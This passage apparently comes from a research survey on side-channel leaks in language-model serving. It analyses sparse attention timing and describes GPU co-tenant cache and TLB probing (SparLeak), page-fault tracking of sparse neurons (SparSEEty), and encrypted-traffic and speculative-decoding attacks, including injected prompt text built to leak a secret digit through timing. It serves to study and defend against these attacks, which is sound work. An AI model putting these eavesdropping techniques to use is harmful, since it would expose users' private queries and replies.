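The rule compares a block with the highest score so far, which may be much lower than the highest score in the whole prompt. Suppose a prompt has 64 blocks. The first contains a sink with a score of 12, and the highest score in each of the others is 4. If the kernel starts at the beginning, it can skip 63 blocks. If it starts at the end, the running maximum stays at 4 until it reaches the sink, so it skips none. The amount of work therefore depends on the order in which the kernel reads the blocks, even though the attention weights are the same.

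An observer who knows how many blocks the kernel skipped therefore also needs to know the processing order before drawing conclusions about the attention weights. An attention sink at the beginning of the prompt may also explain most of the skipped blocks. If so, a fast run would mainly show that the prompt has a sink, as nearly all prompts do.

Yuan, Shinn and colleagues tested the reverse order on two tasks, hoping that recent tokens would raise the maximum early. They describe the effect as generally negligible, though somewhat helpful on one task. But they compared accuracy with the same share of blocks skipped, so their results don't show how much the order changed the running time.

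### How much time skipping saves

The kernel measurements on a B200 GPU show how running time depends on the share of blocks skipped. The prefill test used one sequence of 64,000 tokens, and the decode test used 148 sequences of 32,000 tokens.

| Stage | Blocks skipped | Speed compared with dense attention |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0% | 1.00× |
| Prefill | 49.2% | 1.33× |
| Prefill | 71.9% | 1.52× |
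| Prefill | 94.2% | 1.77× |
| Decode | 0% | 0.98× |
| Decode | 46.7% | 1.25× |
| Decode | 73.2% | 1.48× |
| Decode | 92.0% | 1.79× |

Skipping nearly all the blocks less than doubles the speed, because the kernel must still read every key and compute every score. In the prefill test, each extra percentage point of skipped blocks reduced the attention time by roughly 0.4% to 0.5% of its original value.

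For a long prompt, that could be noticeable. In the worked example, attention over 65,536 tokens takes about 2.8 seconds, and one percentage point changes the time by about 12 ms, more than the 5 ms of noise assumed earlier. For a prompt of 5,800 tokens, the change is only about 0.1 ms. These estimates assume that the measured savings carry over to other lengths and hardware.

The observer would also have to know the prompt's length very accurately. At 65,536 tokens, about 100 extra tokens add 12 ms, as much as a one-percentage-point change in the share of skipped blocks. That share also depends on length. With the threshold λ fixed at 0.001, Llama-3.1-8B skipped 23% of blocks at 4,000 tokens and 75% at 64,000. Yuan, Shinn and colleagues therefore make λ inversely proportional to length, which kept the share between 47% and 54% when they aimed for 50%.

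Those figures are averages, and prompts of the same length can still differ. Some calibration results suggest that the type of task matters. Skipping about half the blocks during decode required a threshold of 4.6 divided by the length for finding a single fact and 5.4 divided by the length for answering questions. For four other tasks, the number to divide was between 9.3 and 11.7. Yuan, Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to more concentrated attention in the first two tasks. If every prompt had the same threshold, the kernel would probably skip more blocks on those two tasks and run faster.

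For a single request with 32,000 tokens of context, the effect on decode might be visible after many steps. Based on the measured speeds, raising the share of skipped blocks from 47% to 61% would reduce attention time by about 5% of its original value. By Ramani and Tantawi's figures for the H100, this would shorten each step by about 0.1 ms, or 200 steps by about 19 ms. On a shared server, other users' contexts would account for most of the attention time.

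Skipping blocks speeds up a complete service less than it speeds up the kernel alone. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests averaging 10,000 input tokens, it reduced both the time to first token and the time per later token by a factor of about 1.1. That test compared running with and without block skipping. The difference between two prompts that both use it would normally be smaller.

Total time also gives only a summary of the pattern. For one query and one head, the number of skipped blocks out of 64 can take 65 values, so it carries at most about 6 bits, while a complete record of which blocks the kernel skipped could carry up to 64 bits. The running time reflects the sum of these counts over all queries, heads and layers, so very different patterns can take the same time. A co-tenant might learn more from the memory reads during decode, a problem that also affects methods that select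 tokens before attending.

### How to test for a leak

The experiments on power, rescaling and skipped blocks measured performance, and none tested whether running time reveals anything about an unknown prompt. A leak through these routes is therefore only predicted from how the hardware and kernels work.

A test would need prompts with the same number of tokens but different attention patterns. One prompt could place the only relevant fact near the beginning of a long document, and another could scatter several relevant facts throughout it. Researchers would record the attention maps to confirm that the patterns differ, and would make the model produce the same output each time. To measure prefill alone, they could stop after one output token.

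The test would have to run with the prefix cache off, and no other requests should run on the GPU. It should also time only the attention kernel or avoid mixture-of-experts models, because the text affects how many tokens each expert receives, which can change the running time even if attention takes the same time. The test should mix the groups of prompts in random order, so that the GPU's gradual warming doesn't make one group look slower.

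The researchers could then compare the two distributions of running times under several conditions:

| Condition | Predicted difference between the prompts |
|---|---|
| Standard kernel, fixed clock speed | None beyond very small hardware effects |
| Standard kernel, near the power limit | A small one that follows the clock speed |
| FlashAttention-4, fixed clock speed | Very small, and related to the number of rescalings |
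| BLASST, fixed clock speed | Several milliseconds or more on long prompts, if the shares of skipped blocks differ |

Recording the power, clock speed, rescalings and skipped blocks would show which mechanism caused any timing difference. For BLASST, the researchers could also set the threshold so low that the kernel never skips a block. If the timing difference then disappears, skipping caused it.

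The number of timings needed to detect a difference depends mostly on its size. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 ms, about three timings of each prompt give an 80% chance of detecting a 12 ms difference at the 5% significance level. A 0.1 ms difference requires about 39,000 timings of each prompt.

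## What leaks when the model attends only to selected tokens?

Dense attention reads every earlier token, so the memory addresses it uses depend on the prompt's length but not on its content. This is slow for long prompts, so several recent models read only a selected part of the KV cache. If the selection depends on the prompt's content, so do the addresses, and another program on the same GPU may be able to detect them.

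### What changes from one prompt to another

How much a sparse method can leak about a prompt's content depends on how its memory reads differ between prompts of the same length. StreamingLLM reads a few initial tokens and the most recent ones regardless of content, so even someone who saw every address would learn nothing about it. During decode, StreamingLLM also hides part of the length, since reading a cache of 1,024 tokens takes as long after 50,000 tokens as after 5,000.

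Top-k methods score every earlier token and read the k highest-scoring ones. The number of tokens they read stays the same, but the memory addresses they read depend on the content. In variable-size methods, the number of tokens also varies, for example when the model reads tokens until they cover a certain share of the attention weight.

One of the three-token texts from the first section had attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the other had one third for each token. A top-k method with k = 2 reads two tokens in both cases. A method that has to cover 90% of the weight needs two tokens of the uneven text, because the two largest weights add up to 0.910, but all three tokens of the even one. It therefore takes longer when attention is spread out.

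An eavesdropper, or a client who notices the shared server slowing down, learns only the total time. A co-tenant may also be able to detect which memory addresses the model accesses.

| What the content changes | Examples | What total time could reveal | What addresses could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Initial tokens plus a recent window | Length | Length |
| Addresses | DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 | Length, and slightly how scattered the selected tokens are | Which parts of the prompt the model reads |
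| Addresses and amount | BLASST, DashAttention | Length, mixed with how concentrated attention is | Which parts the model reads, and how many |

As with skipped blocks, the addresses can carry far more information than the amount of work. The choice of 2,048 tokens out of 8,192 could carry up to about 6,600 bits, though real selections are much more predictable and so carry less.

Designers accept content-dependent selection because it makes models more accurate. A fixed pattern can keep irrelevant text and miss a relevant passage (*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Long-Context Modeling with Dynamic Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Memory-Constrained LLM Inference*, Xiong, Zou and colleagues used the input to predict which tokens to select, and improved accuracy by 12% to 20% over a block-sparse method that uses similar resources during prefill.

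Current open-weight models differ in this respect. The GLM-5 series uses DeepSeek's top-k method, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. Recent Qwen models and Kimi K3 still have dense attention layers. Variable-size selection seems to be more common in research designs and in add-ons for existing models. For instance, DashAttention chooses blocks with a function that can give some of them a weight of exactly zero, so the number of blocks it reads varies.

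### How DeepSeek's models choose what to read

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes the best-known top-k method. For each new token, a small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token s:

Iₛ = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

The new token supplies a query qⱼ and a weight wⱼ for each of the indexer's heads, and the earlier token supplies a short key kₛ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

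Suppose the indexer has two heads with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. An earlier token whose key gives products of 3 and −1 scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1. Another with products of 1 and 4 scores 1.9, and one with −2 and 2 scores 0.6. If k were 2, the main attention would read the stored entries of the tokens that scored 2.1 and 1.9, but not the entry of the token that scored 0.6.

DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate dense attention by matching its scores to the attention weights summed over all heads. The selected addresses therefore show roughly which tokens have high attention weights, but not how high those weights are. All heads in a layer share one selection, so a spy could obtain only one pattern per layer.

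The total work still depends on length. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that the indexer must score all preceding tokens in every layer, so its computation grows with the square of the length. *AttentionIndex* (2026) describes this selection as exhaustive and proposes a faster approximation using an inverted-file index, which groups keys so that a search can skip most of them. Such a search would read different memory addresses for different prompts, which could add a second leak.

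A short prompt leaks nothing through the selection, because DeepSeek-V3.2 selects every earlier token when there are at most 2,048 of them. By the end of a 5,800-token prompt, the average length in the commercial trace described earlier, the model reads about 35% of the earlier tokens. DeepSeek also has a prefill mode for short prompts that imitates the selection with a mask. If this mode reads every token and then discards the unselected ones, as masked attention usually does, the memory addresses it reads don't reveal the selection either.

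*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer design with two kinds of layers. In one, the model merges every four tokens into one cache entry and selects which entries to read. In the other, it merges far more tokens into each entry and reads them all, so the addresses it reads don't depend on the content. Both kinds also read the most recent tokens in full. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, an online summary of the larger model, the selective layers read 1,024 entries, and the other layers merge 128 tokens into each entry.

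The selection therefore reveals nothing until the prompt exceeds about 4,096 tokens. For longer prompts, the address of a selected entry gives a position only to within a few tokens, and only about half the layers select anything. But with the full context of a million tokens, the model would choose 1,024 of 250,000 entries, so the selection could reveal far more than it does for an ordinary prompt.

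A fixed k also doesn't guarantee a fixed running time when part of the cache is stored outside the GPU's memory. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, lists HiSparse, a feature that extends DeepSeek-V4's KV cache into the CPU's memory. The GPU then presumably has to fetch any selected entries it doesn't already hold. The number of missing entries could depend on the content, and a spy that monitors main memory, like the one in the cross-GPU attack, might notice the transfers.

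### How quickly the selection changes

An attacker who wants to record the selection needs to know how long it lasts. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (Levy, 2026) added a DeepSeek-style indexer to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and trained only the indexer. The models generated 200 tokens for each of 50 test sequences, with k set to 64, 128 or 256, while a log recorded every layer's selection.

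On average, 55% of the tokens selected at each step were not selected at the previous step, and a token stayed selected for fewer than two steps in a row. Over 50 steps, the model selected 5.15 times k different tokens (about 660 for k = 128), where k is the number selected at each step. If tokens never returned after dropping out, the total would be about 28 times k (1 + 49 × 0.55), so many tokens must drop out and come back. Consecutive layers shared only 36% of their selections.

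Because the selection changes so quickly, each step and each layer can give a spy new evidence, but the spy has only one chance to record each selection and can't average several steps to remove noise. Levy also trained a predictor to guess the next selection, and it did only slightly better than repeating the previous one. The selection apparently depends strongly on the token the model is processing, so it might help a spy identify that token.

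The exact figures may not apply to DeepSeek's models. The test sequences had only 500 to 1,500 tokens, so for k = 256 the average of 5.15 times k would be about 1,300 tokens, nearly the length of the longest sequences. DeepSeek also trained the whole model to work with token selection and uses a much larger k on much longer prompts.

Levy found that the model used only 35% of the average KV cache page it fetched. Scattered selections therefore require more page reads than clustered ones for the same number of selected tokens, k. Suppose k is 128 and a page holds 16 tokens. A layer would read 8 fully used pages, but about 23 pages at 35% use. Levy's performance model adds 200 nanoseconds for each page missing from the GPU's cache, so the 15 extra pages would add about 3 microseconds per layer, or 0.1 ms over 32 layers. The difference would be smaller on a real GPU, which fetches many pages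 at once. A remote observer would hardly notice it, but a co-tenant doesn't have to rely on the total time.

### How a co-tenant can detect the selected pages

SparLeak, by Chen and colleagues, is the first published attack on the memory accesses of sparse attention. The attacker's program runs with ordinary user permissions on the same GPU as the victim's model. It can't read the victim's memory or see which addresses the victim uses.

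The victim is an application that puts the same public system prompt before every private query. The system prompt's keys and values stay in the same place in GPU memory between requests. For each query token, the model selects some tokens of the system prompt, and the selection changes with the query. The spy can therefore learn about the query by detecting which pages of the system prompt the model reads, without finding the query itself in memory.

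Before the attack, the spy finds which parts of its own memory compete with each of these pages for space in a shared cache. It then uses a different technique for each phase of the victim's request.

During prefill, the spy uses a technique similar to Prime+Probe on the L2 cache, which every program on the GPU shares. The more often the victim reads a page, the more of the spy's data those reads displace. By the end of prefill, the spy has a rough count of reads for every page of the system prompt.

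During decode, the spy uses the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache that records where each memory page is physically located. For each page of the system prompt, the spy accesses a page of its own whose TLB entry competes with the victim's, waits about one decode step, and then times a second access. If the second access is slow, the victim has probably read the corresponding page and pushed out the spy's entry. By repeating this, the spy gets one yes-or-no result per page for every output token.

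Only the TLB technique clearly depends on a clock. Chen and colleagues say their spy measures the delays of its own probes, but the cache technique comes from earlier work with "timer-free" in its title. Blocking access to precise timers might therefore stop the decode attack but not the prefill attack.

A page holds the keys and values of several tokens, so the spy can't tell directly which of them the model selected. Chen and colleagues estimate this from typical patterns, a step they call reconstruction. A few tokens usually account for most of the reads on a frequently read page, while reads on a rarely read page are spread more evenly. A small neural network then uses the estimated pattern to predict a property of the query or the next output token.

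### What the attack recovered

Chen and colleagues tested LongChat-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B on one NVIDIA L20 GPU. They ran each model with three kinds of sparse attention, which selected tokens using the model's internal activations, scores for whole blocks, or a small learned predictor. The queries came from collections of medical, financial and legal text.

The table averages the success rates over the nine combinations of model and selection method. The chance column shows the success rate of random guessing if all labels are equally common. "Raw" refers to the page counts the spy measured, "reconstructed" to the complete attack, and "true selection" to the benchmark described earlier, in which the classifier has the true record of selected tokens.

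| Property of the query | Labels | Chance | Raw | Reconstructed | True selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 60 | 1.7% | 69% | 88% | 91% |
| Age | 8 | 12.5% | 71% | 88% | 90% |
| Gender | 2 | 50% | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| Blood type | 8 | 12.5% | 70% | 86% | 89% |
| Financial entity | 70 | 1.4% | 73% | 87% | 91% |
| Financial period | 4 | 25% | 81% | 96% | 97% |
| Financial topic | 5 | 20% | 77% | 91% | 94% |
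| Legal domain | 15 | 6.7% | 79% | 92% | 96% |
| Legal role | 8 | 12.5% | 79% | 96% | 98% |
| Location | 20 | 5% | 71% | 87% | 90% |

The complete attack was right 90.9% of the time across all ten properties. This was well above chance, especially for illnesses and financial entities, and within about three percentage points of a classifier given the true selection. Measurement noise and coarse pages therefore reduced the attack's accuracy only slightly in this setup.

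The selection method mattered more than the model. Success averaged 86.4% when the model used its activations to choose tokens, about 91% with block scores and 95.5% with learned predictors. For blood type on LLaMA3-8B, success ranged from 55% to 99.8%. DeepSeek's indexer is also a learned predictor, so the method that leaked most in these tests is the closest to what current models use. But Chen and colleagues didn't test a DeepSeek model.

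The decode attack recovered 87.3% of output tokens on average, ranging from 84.6% to 89.4% across text collections. At that average rate, about 38 tokens in a 300-token answer would be wrong. A reader could probably still follow most of the answer, though the errors might fall on the names and numbers that matter most.

The chance level for tokens is harder to state. The classifier chose from a restricted list of tokens that had appeared in the attacker's own practice data for the same task, which made guessing easier but meant it could never recover a word outside the list. Answers to similar medical questions contain many predictable phrases, so the fairest comparison would be with a language model that guesses each token from the preceding ones without any side channel. Chen and colleagues leave the effect of the restricted list to their supplementary material.

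### Where does the gain from reconstruction come from?

Reconstruction raised the average success rate for query properties from about 75% to 91%, and for illnesses by 19 points. This is surprising because it works only from the page counts. Suppose two illnesses produce exactly the same counts. Reconstruction then produces the same estimated pattern for both, and no classifier can tell them apart. More generally,

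I(secret; reconstructed pattern) ≤ I(secret; page counts)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. With enough training data, the best possible classifier would do at least as well on the raw counts.

Processing can still help a real classifier that has little data or expects its input in another form. Chen and colleagues trained their main classifiers on true token selections recorded on their own copy of the model. Raw page counts look quite different from those records, but reconstruction converts the counts into a similar form.

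A separate experiment supports this explanation. An attacker who doesn't have the model's weights can send their own queries to the victim's service while the spy records page traces on the same GPU. Classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained directly on such traces were right 90.97% of the time for query properties and 86.65% for output tokens, almost the same as the main attack. The page traces therefore seem to contain the information, and the low raw scores probably reflect a mismatch between training and test data, since the classifiers behind those scores weren't trained on page traces.

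Page traces may therefore reveal more than the raw scores indicate. The attack apparently doesn't need reconstruction, so a defender who considered 75% tolerable because reconstruction seemed difficult would underestimate it.

### How much the conditions helped

The complete attack, like the benchmark, benefited from a known system prompt and from medical queries that templates made unusually regular. Many open-source applications publish their system prompts, and a long-running server may well keep the prompt in the same memory pages, as the attack requires. But the approach wouldn't work on a private conversation without a known beginning, or on a document that the user uploads, because the attacker couldn't practise on that text or calibrate probes for its pages.

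Chen and colleagues used 5,000 queries per model and kept the training and test queries separate, but a test query could apparently still follow a template that appeared in the training queries. The success rate also covers only queries that mention the property being inferred. It therefore doesn't measure whether the classifier can recognise a query that mentions no illness, which an eavesdropper on ordinary traffic would need to do.

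Small pages may be the condition least likely to hold in practice. Chen and colleagues studied pages of 5 to 20 tokens, although they note that GPU memory pages range from 64 KB to 2 MB. LLaMA3-8B stores about 4 KB per token in each layer, so if the cache keeps each layer's tokens together, a 64 KB page holds 16 tokens and a 2 MB page holds 512. In one of their examples, the system prompt and query totaled about 2,000 tokens, which would fill only four of the larger pages per layer. If the model selected 200 tokens at each step, it would probably read all four pages nearly every time, and the yes-or-no record from the TLB would be almost the same for every output token. The page counts from prefill could still vary, but there would be very few of them.

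These results may not carry over to DeepSeek's models. When a model selects 200 of 2,000 tokens, as in that example, the selection can vary widely, but DeepSeek-V3.2 would select every token in a prompt of that length. Longer prompts could still expose its selection, though this hasn't been tested with SparLeak.

The victims were also slow, taking 50 to 70 ms per decode step, compared with 6.8 ms for the similar-sized Llama model on an H100. The spy must probe all the pages within one step, so a server as fast as the H100 would give it roughly a tenth to a seventh of the time.

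Finally, the spy and the victim shared an unpartitioned GPU. Partitioning the caches would block the attack as described, although another attack, covered in the section on length, crosses GPU partitions. The spy slowed prefill by only 1% to 3% and decode by 4% to 6%, which a victim could easily mistake for ordinary load. Collecting the practice data took only about an hour of model time for query properties and 13 to 20 hours for output tokens.

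### Hiding the selection

Chen and colleagues tested a defence that replaces some of the selected tokens with random ones. The table shows its effect on the financial queries. Attack success is averaged over query properties and output tokens. ROUGE, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much the model's answer overlaps with a reference answer.

| Model | Attack success, none replaced | Attack success, 30% replaced | ROUGE, none replaced | ROUGE, 30% replaced |
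|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B | 89.5% | 76.2% | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 90.1% | 72.7% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 76.0% | 0.42 | 0.26 |

This defense harms the model's answers more than it hinders the attack. On LLaMA3-8B, the answers lost two thirds of their ROUGE score, while the attack still succeeded nearly three quarters of the time. Replacing only 10% of the tokens reduced the attack's success by about five points and lowered ROUGE from 0.48 to 0.35. An attacker might also recover some of the lost accuracy by training on traces that include the random tokens.

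The damage occurs because the model loses tokens it needs. Reading extra tokens and ignoring them would hide the selection without affecting the answer, but it would use up some of the time sparse attention saves. Chen and colleagues mention such dummy reads, along with fixed access schedules, separate caches for each customer and detection of repeated probing, but didn't measure any of them.

A version of this defence that takes less computation might be enough against this particular attack. Because the spy watches only the public system prompt, the model could read all of that prompt at every step and apply sparse attention to the rest. For a 2,000-token system prompt, this would add about as many tokens to each step as DeepSeek-V3.2 normally selects (2,048). The model's reads of the user's own text would still depend on the content, but the spy has no calibrated probes for those pages.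 The defence would need testing, particularly against an attacker who finds another way to locate those pages.

### Skipping neurons instead of tokens

Content-dependent memory access can also occur outside attention. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the feed-forward networks that process each token separately. Many neurons in these networks output zero for a given token, so some systems save time by not loading the weights that would multiply those zeros. The weights these systems load therefore depend on the token.

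The attack tracks which memory pages the model reads, and it uses neither attention nor timing. The victim's model runs on CPUs inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, which is supposed to protect its memory even from the operator of the host computer. But the host still manages the virtual machine's memory pages and can block access to any of them. When the model tries to read a blocked page, the processor reports a page fault to the host, which records the access and lets the model continue. A page fault either happens or doesn't, so the attacker has no noisy delays to interpret.

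Each neuron's weights take up 6 to 8 KB, more than a 4 KB memory page, so some pages hold weights from only one neuron. A fault on such a page identifies that neuron, so the attacker avoids SparLeak's problem of many tokens sharing a page.

To recover the text, Jo and colleagues run their own copy of the model on the tokens they have recovered so far. They go through the next tokens from most to least likely and choose the first one that would activate the same neurons as the victim's token. In principle, 15 neurons could distinguish about 32,000 tokens, because they have 32,768 combinations of active and inactive states, but each neuron would have to be active for half of all tokens, independently of the others. A neuron that is active for only 1.5% of tokens gives about 0.11 bits, so the attack needs more neurons when they are rarely active.

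Monitoring 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to recover both prompts and answers almost perfectly in five models. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original text and is 1 for an exact match, exceeded 0.95 throughout. Monitoring slowed the models by 3.7% to 7.2%.

Like SparLeak, the attack needs favourable conditions. The attacker controls the host and has the model's weights, although small private modifications to the model didn't prevent recovery. In Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, few neurons produce exact zeros, so Jo and colleagues set the smaller half of the values to zero. They also considered a system that runs the more active half of the neurons on a GPU, where the attacker can't observe them. The attack still recovered the text perfectly for three models, but the score for OPT-6.7b fell to 0.03 because its most informative neurons were among those on the GPU.

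Loading all the weights would remove the leak, but Jo and colleagues cite speedups of up to twofold from skipping weights. Shuffling the neurons' positions in memory and encrypting the model file would make the attack harder. But if the positions then stayed fixed, an attacker who can send their own prompts could still learn which pages correspond to which tokens. Preventing that would require continually moving the data, as a technique called oblivious RAM does, which would add considerably more overhead.

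## Can timing reveal the topic of a prompt, and is attention the cause?

An attacker must run a program on the victim's GPU to observe a sparse model's memory reads. Several studies have inferred a prompt's topic from the encrypted reply alone, which an eavesdropper can capture from the network. Most services send each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready, so even a short reply produces a long series of packet sizes and arrival times.

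Encryption adds a constant number of bytes to each message, so a packet's size reveals the length of the text it carries. A packet that carries "doctor" is five bytes longer than one that carries "a". In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of replies and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

### Finding one topic in encrypted traffic

*Whisper Leak*, by Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft, tested 28 commercial models. The target topic was whether money laundering is legal. A language model wrote 100 versions of the question, and the researchers sent each version 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted random spaces into the prompts to reduce the effect of caching. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes, the gaps between packets, or both, and tested them on 20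 versions of the question left out of training.

The study scores the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 46%, because that is the topic's share of the data.

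The best score was above 98% for 12 of the 28 models in the detailed results, although the paper's text reports 17. The table lists the best result from three types of classifier for some of the models.

| Model (provider) | Packet size only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 99.4% | 65.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
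| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 91.0% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 74.9% | 57.6% | 77.5% |

The near-perfect scores came from packet sizes. Timing alone scored between 57.6% and 85.4% across the 28 models, better than guessing but much less reliable than packet sizes. Adding timing to packet size made almost no difference for the most vulnerable models, but it helped considerably with Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six tokens per packet.

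Even the timing scores may partly reflect the length of the reply. Two of the three classifiers received the gaps as a list, padded with zeros to a fixed length, so the number of zeros showed how many packets the reply had taken. McDonald and Bar Or did not make the replies equally long.

The topic was also very narrow. A hundred versions of nearly the same question probably produce similar answers, while the Quora questions ranged from rainbows to job screening. The classifiers may have learned to recognise one kind of answer, which is easier than recognising every conversation about financial crime.

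### How speculative decoding leaks information

Many services speed up decode with speculative decoding, which makes predictable text arrive faster. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The large model accepts the predicted tokens up to the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself.

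Suppose a reply so far reads "Wash your hands with soap and", and the draft model guesses "warm water for twenty". The large model accepts "warm water for" but replaces "twenty" with "at", so the round produces four tokens. The draft model then guesses "least twenty seconds" and a full stop. The large model accepts all four tokens and adds "Then", which makes five. If the next word is an unusual drug name that the draft model gets wrong, the third round produces only one token. An eavesdropper could see packets containing four, five and one tokens, or bursts of four, five and one packets if the service sends every token separately.

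Suppose each guess takes 2 ms and each check by the large model takes 30 ms. A round with four guesses then takes 38 ms, however many of them are right. If each guess is right with probability p, independently of the others, a round with k guesses produces on average

tokens per round = (1 − pᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 3.36 tokens per round, or about 11 ms per token. With p = 0.5, it is 1.94 tokens per round, or about 20 ms per token. A 100-token reply therefore takes about 1.1 seconds if easy to predict and 2.0 seconds if hard. Attention takes nearly the same time in every round, but the harder reply needs more rounds.

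### Attacks on faster decoding

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, showed that eavesdroppers can exploit such timing differences. They list speculative decoding among the speedup methods that make a model's running time depend on the data, and FlashAttention among those that don't.

They timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's replies to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and to hard ones, such as writing a program that checks for prime numbers. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. A preview version from the following winter was about 10% faster on the easy requests than on the hard ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast. OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed, but a speedup that depends on how predictable the text is would explain the pattern.

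Carlini and Nasr also tried to distinguish requests for medical advice from requests for help with programming. On open-source systems with five different speedups, they succeeded 89.5% to 99.8% of the time after observing several turns of a conversation. On the ChatGPT website, accuracy from a single reply was 79% for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing. They used only the first 400 packets of each reply and discarded shorter replies, so the total length could not reveal the topic. But the classifier received packet sizes as well as timings, so the result doesn't measure timing alone.

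Timing attacks can depend on packet sizes. Using timing alone, Carlini and Nasr could distinguish two known prompts to Claude 3 Opus only 60% of the time, because some packets contained several tokens. When they used packet sizes to count the tokens in each packet and corrected the timings accordingly, the success rate rose to 100%.

An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can create a timing difference deliberately. In one experiment, the prompt contained a secret number, and the attacker added a question about whether its first digit was, for example, 7. Automated rephrasing made the question so awkward that the draft model always answered no, while the large model usually answered correctly. When the large model correctly answered yes, it rejected the draft model's guess, which delayed the second token. The best wording produced the intended timing difference 97.2% of the time.

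Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used the number of accepted guesses to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. Across four types of speculative decoding, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% when the model's replies had little randomness (a temperature of 0.3), and from 24% to 99.6% at a temperature of 1.0. Random guessing would be correct 2% of the time.

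The attacker in these tests had already recorded replies to the same 50 questions. When the user rephrased a question, accuracy fell to between about 19% and 40% in the three systems. The rephrased questions are a better test of whether the attack can recognise a topic and not just a familiar question.

Wei and colleagues also compared how well packet sizes and arrival times identified a question when the server was more than 1,500 miles away. Sizes identified it 77.6% of the time and arrival times only 14.4%. Simulated heavy load reduced the accuracy of arrival times to 6.4% but didn't affect that of sizes. The size attack also used some timing information, because it combined packets that arrived within 55 ms of each other. This was to group tokens from the same round, which didn't require measuring the gaps precisely.

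Packet size depends on word length as well as the number of tokens. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues considered a system that pads every token to the same length. The attack was still more than 50% accurate, so the number of accepted guesses was informative by itself.

Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) analysed these leaks using indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography. In the usual form of the test, a user sends one of two prompts at random, and an observer uses the encrypted traffic to identify which one was sent. An observer who is right with probability s has an advantage of 2s − 1, so guessing gives 0 and a 75% success rate gives 0.5. The traffic is secure in this sense if no practical observer has more than a negligible advantage.

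Soleimani and colleagues showed that real services fail their version of this requirement. Their attack recovers the sizes of tokens and whether the service used certain speedups to generate them. It predicted private attributes in medical and financial applications with 71% to 92% accuracy on vLLM and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT. Failing an indistinguishability test can show that the traffic leaks information, but it doesn't identify the cause, because any difference in the packets can make a service fail.

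### Would the signal remain if attention took no time?

Attention helps determine what a model writes, so it influences the length of the reply, the sizes of its tokens and how many guesses the large model accepts. But all three would be the same if attention took no time. An eavesdropper could still infer the topic from them, just as *Time Will Tell* inferred the language of a translation from the number of output tokens.

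For short questions like those in *Whisper Leak*, differences in dense attention time would be far too small to explain the results. By Ramani and Tantawi's figures, reading a context of 300 tokens adds about 0.017 ms to each decode step. A 4% change in the speed of attention would change that time by less than a millionth of a second, while internet delays vary by milliseconds. Sparse attention would not explain the results either, since a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 reads every token in such a short context.

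Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *NetEcho* on whether speculation is a cause. They tried to identify which of ten topics a medical or legal prompt was about, using only the number of tokens in each group that arrived together. When the service used speculative decoding or multi-token prediction, a related technique, accuracy was 73% to 78% on the medical prompts and 54% to 65% on the legal ones. With GPT-4o, where they observed neither technique, accuracy was 10% to 11%, about the same as guessing.

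The number of groups still showed how long each GPT-4o reply was, so reply length apparently revealed little about these topics. But when the classifier also received the length of the text in each packet, its accuracy on GPT-4o rose to 73% for the medical prompts and 81% for the legal ones. The text lengths therefore carried information about the topic even without a signal from speculation. The comparison is confounded because the services ran different models. It also conflicts with Soleimani and colleagues' results for ChatGPT, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's way of streaming text hides the pattern.

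Timing was more informative than packet size in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models, 100 times each. The prompts fell into six categories, such as summaries, programming and mathematics. For each model, the researchers trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's category and tested it on prompts that were not in its training data.

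With only the reply's packets, accuracy averaged 67.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. (The abstract gives 76.7%, which does not match the detailed results.) Accuracy was 55.4% with timing alone and 49.1% with packet size alone. The encrypted request alone gave 51.7% because prompts in some categories were much longer than in others, so the main test excluded the request packets.

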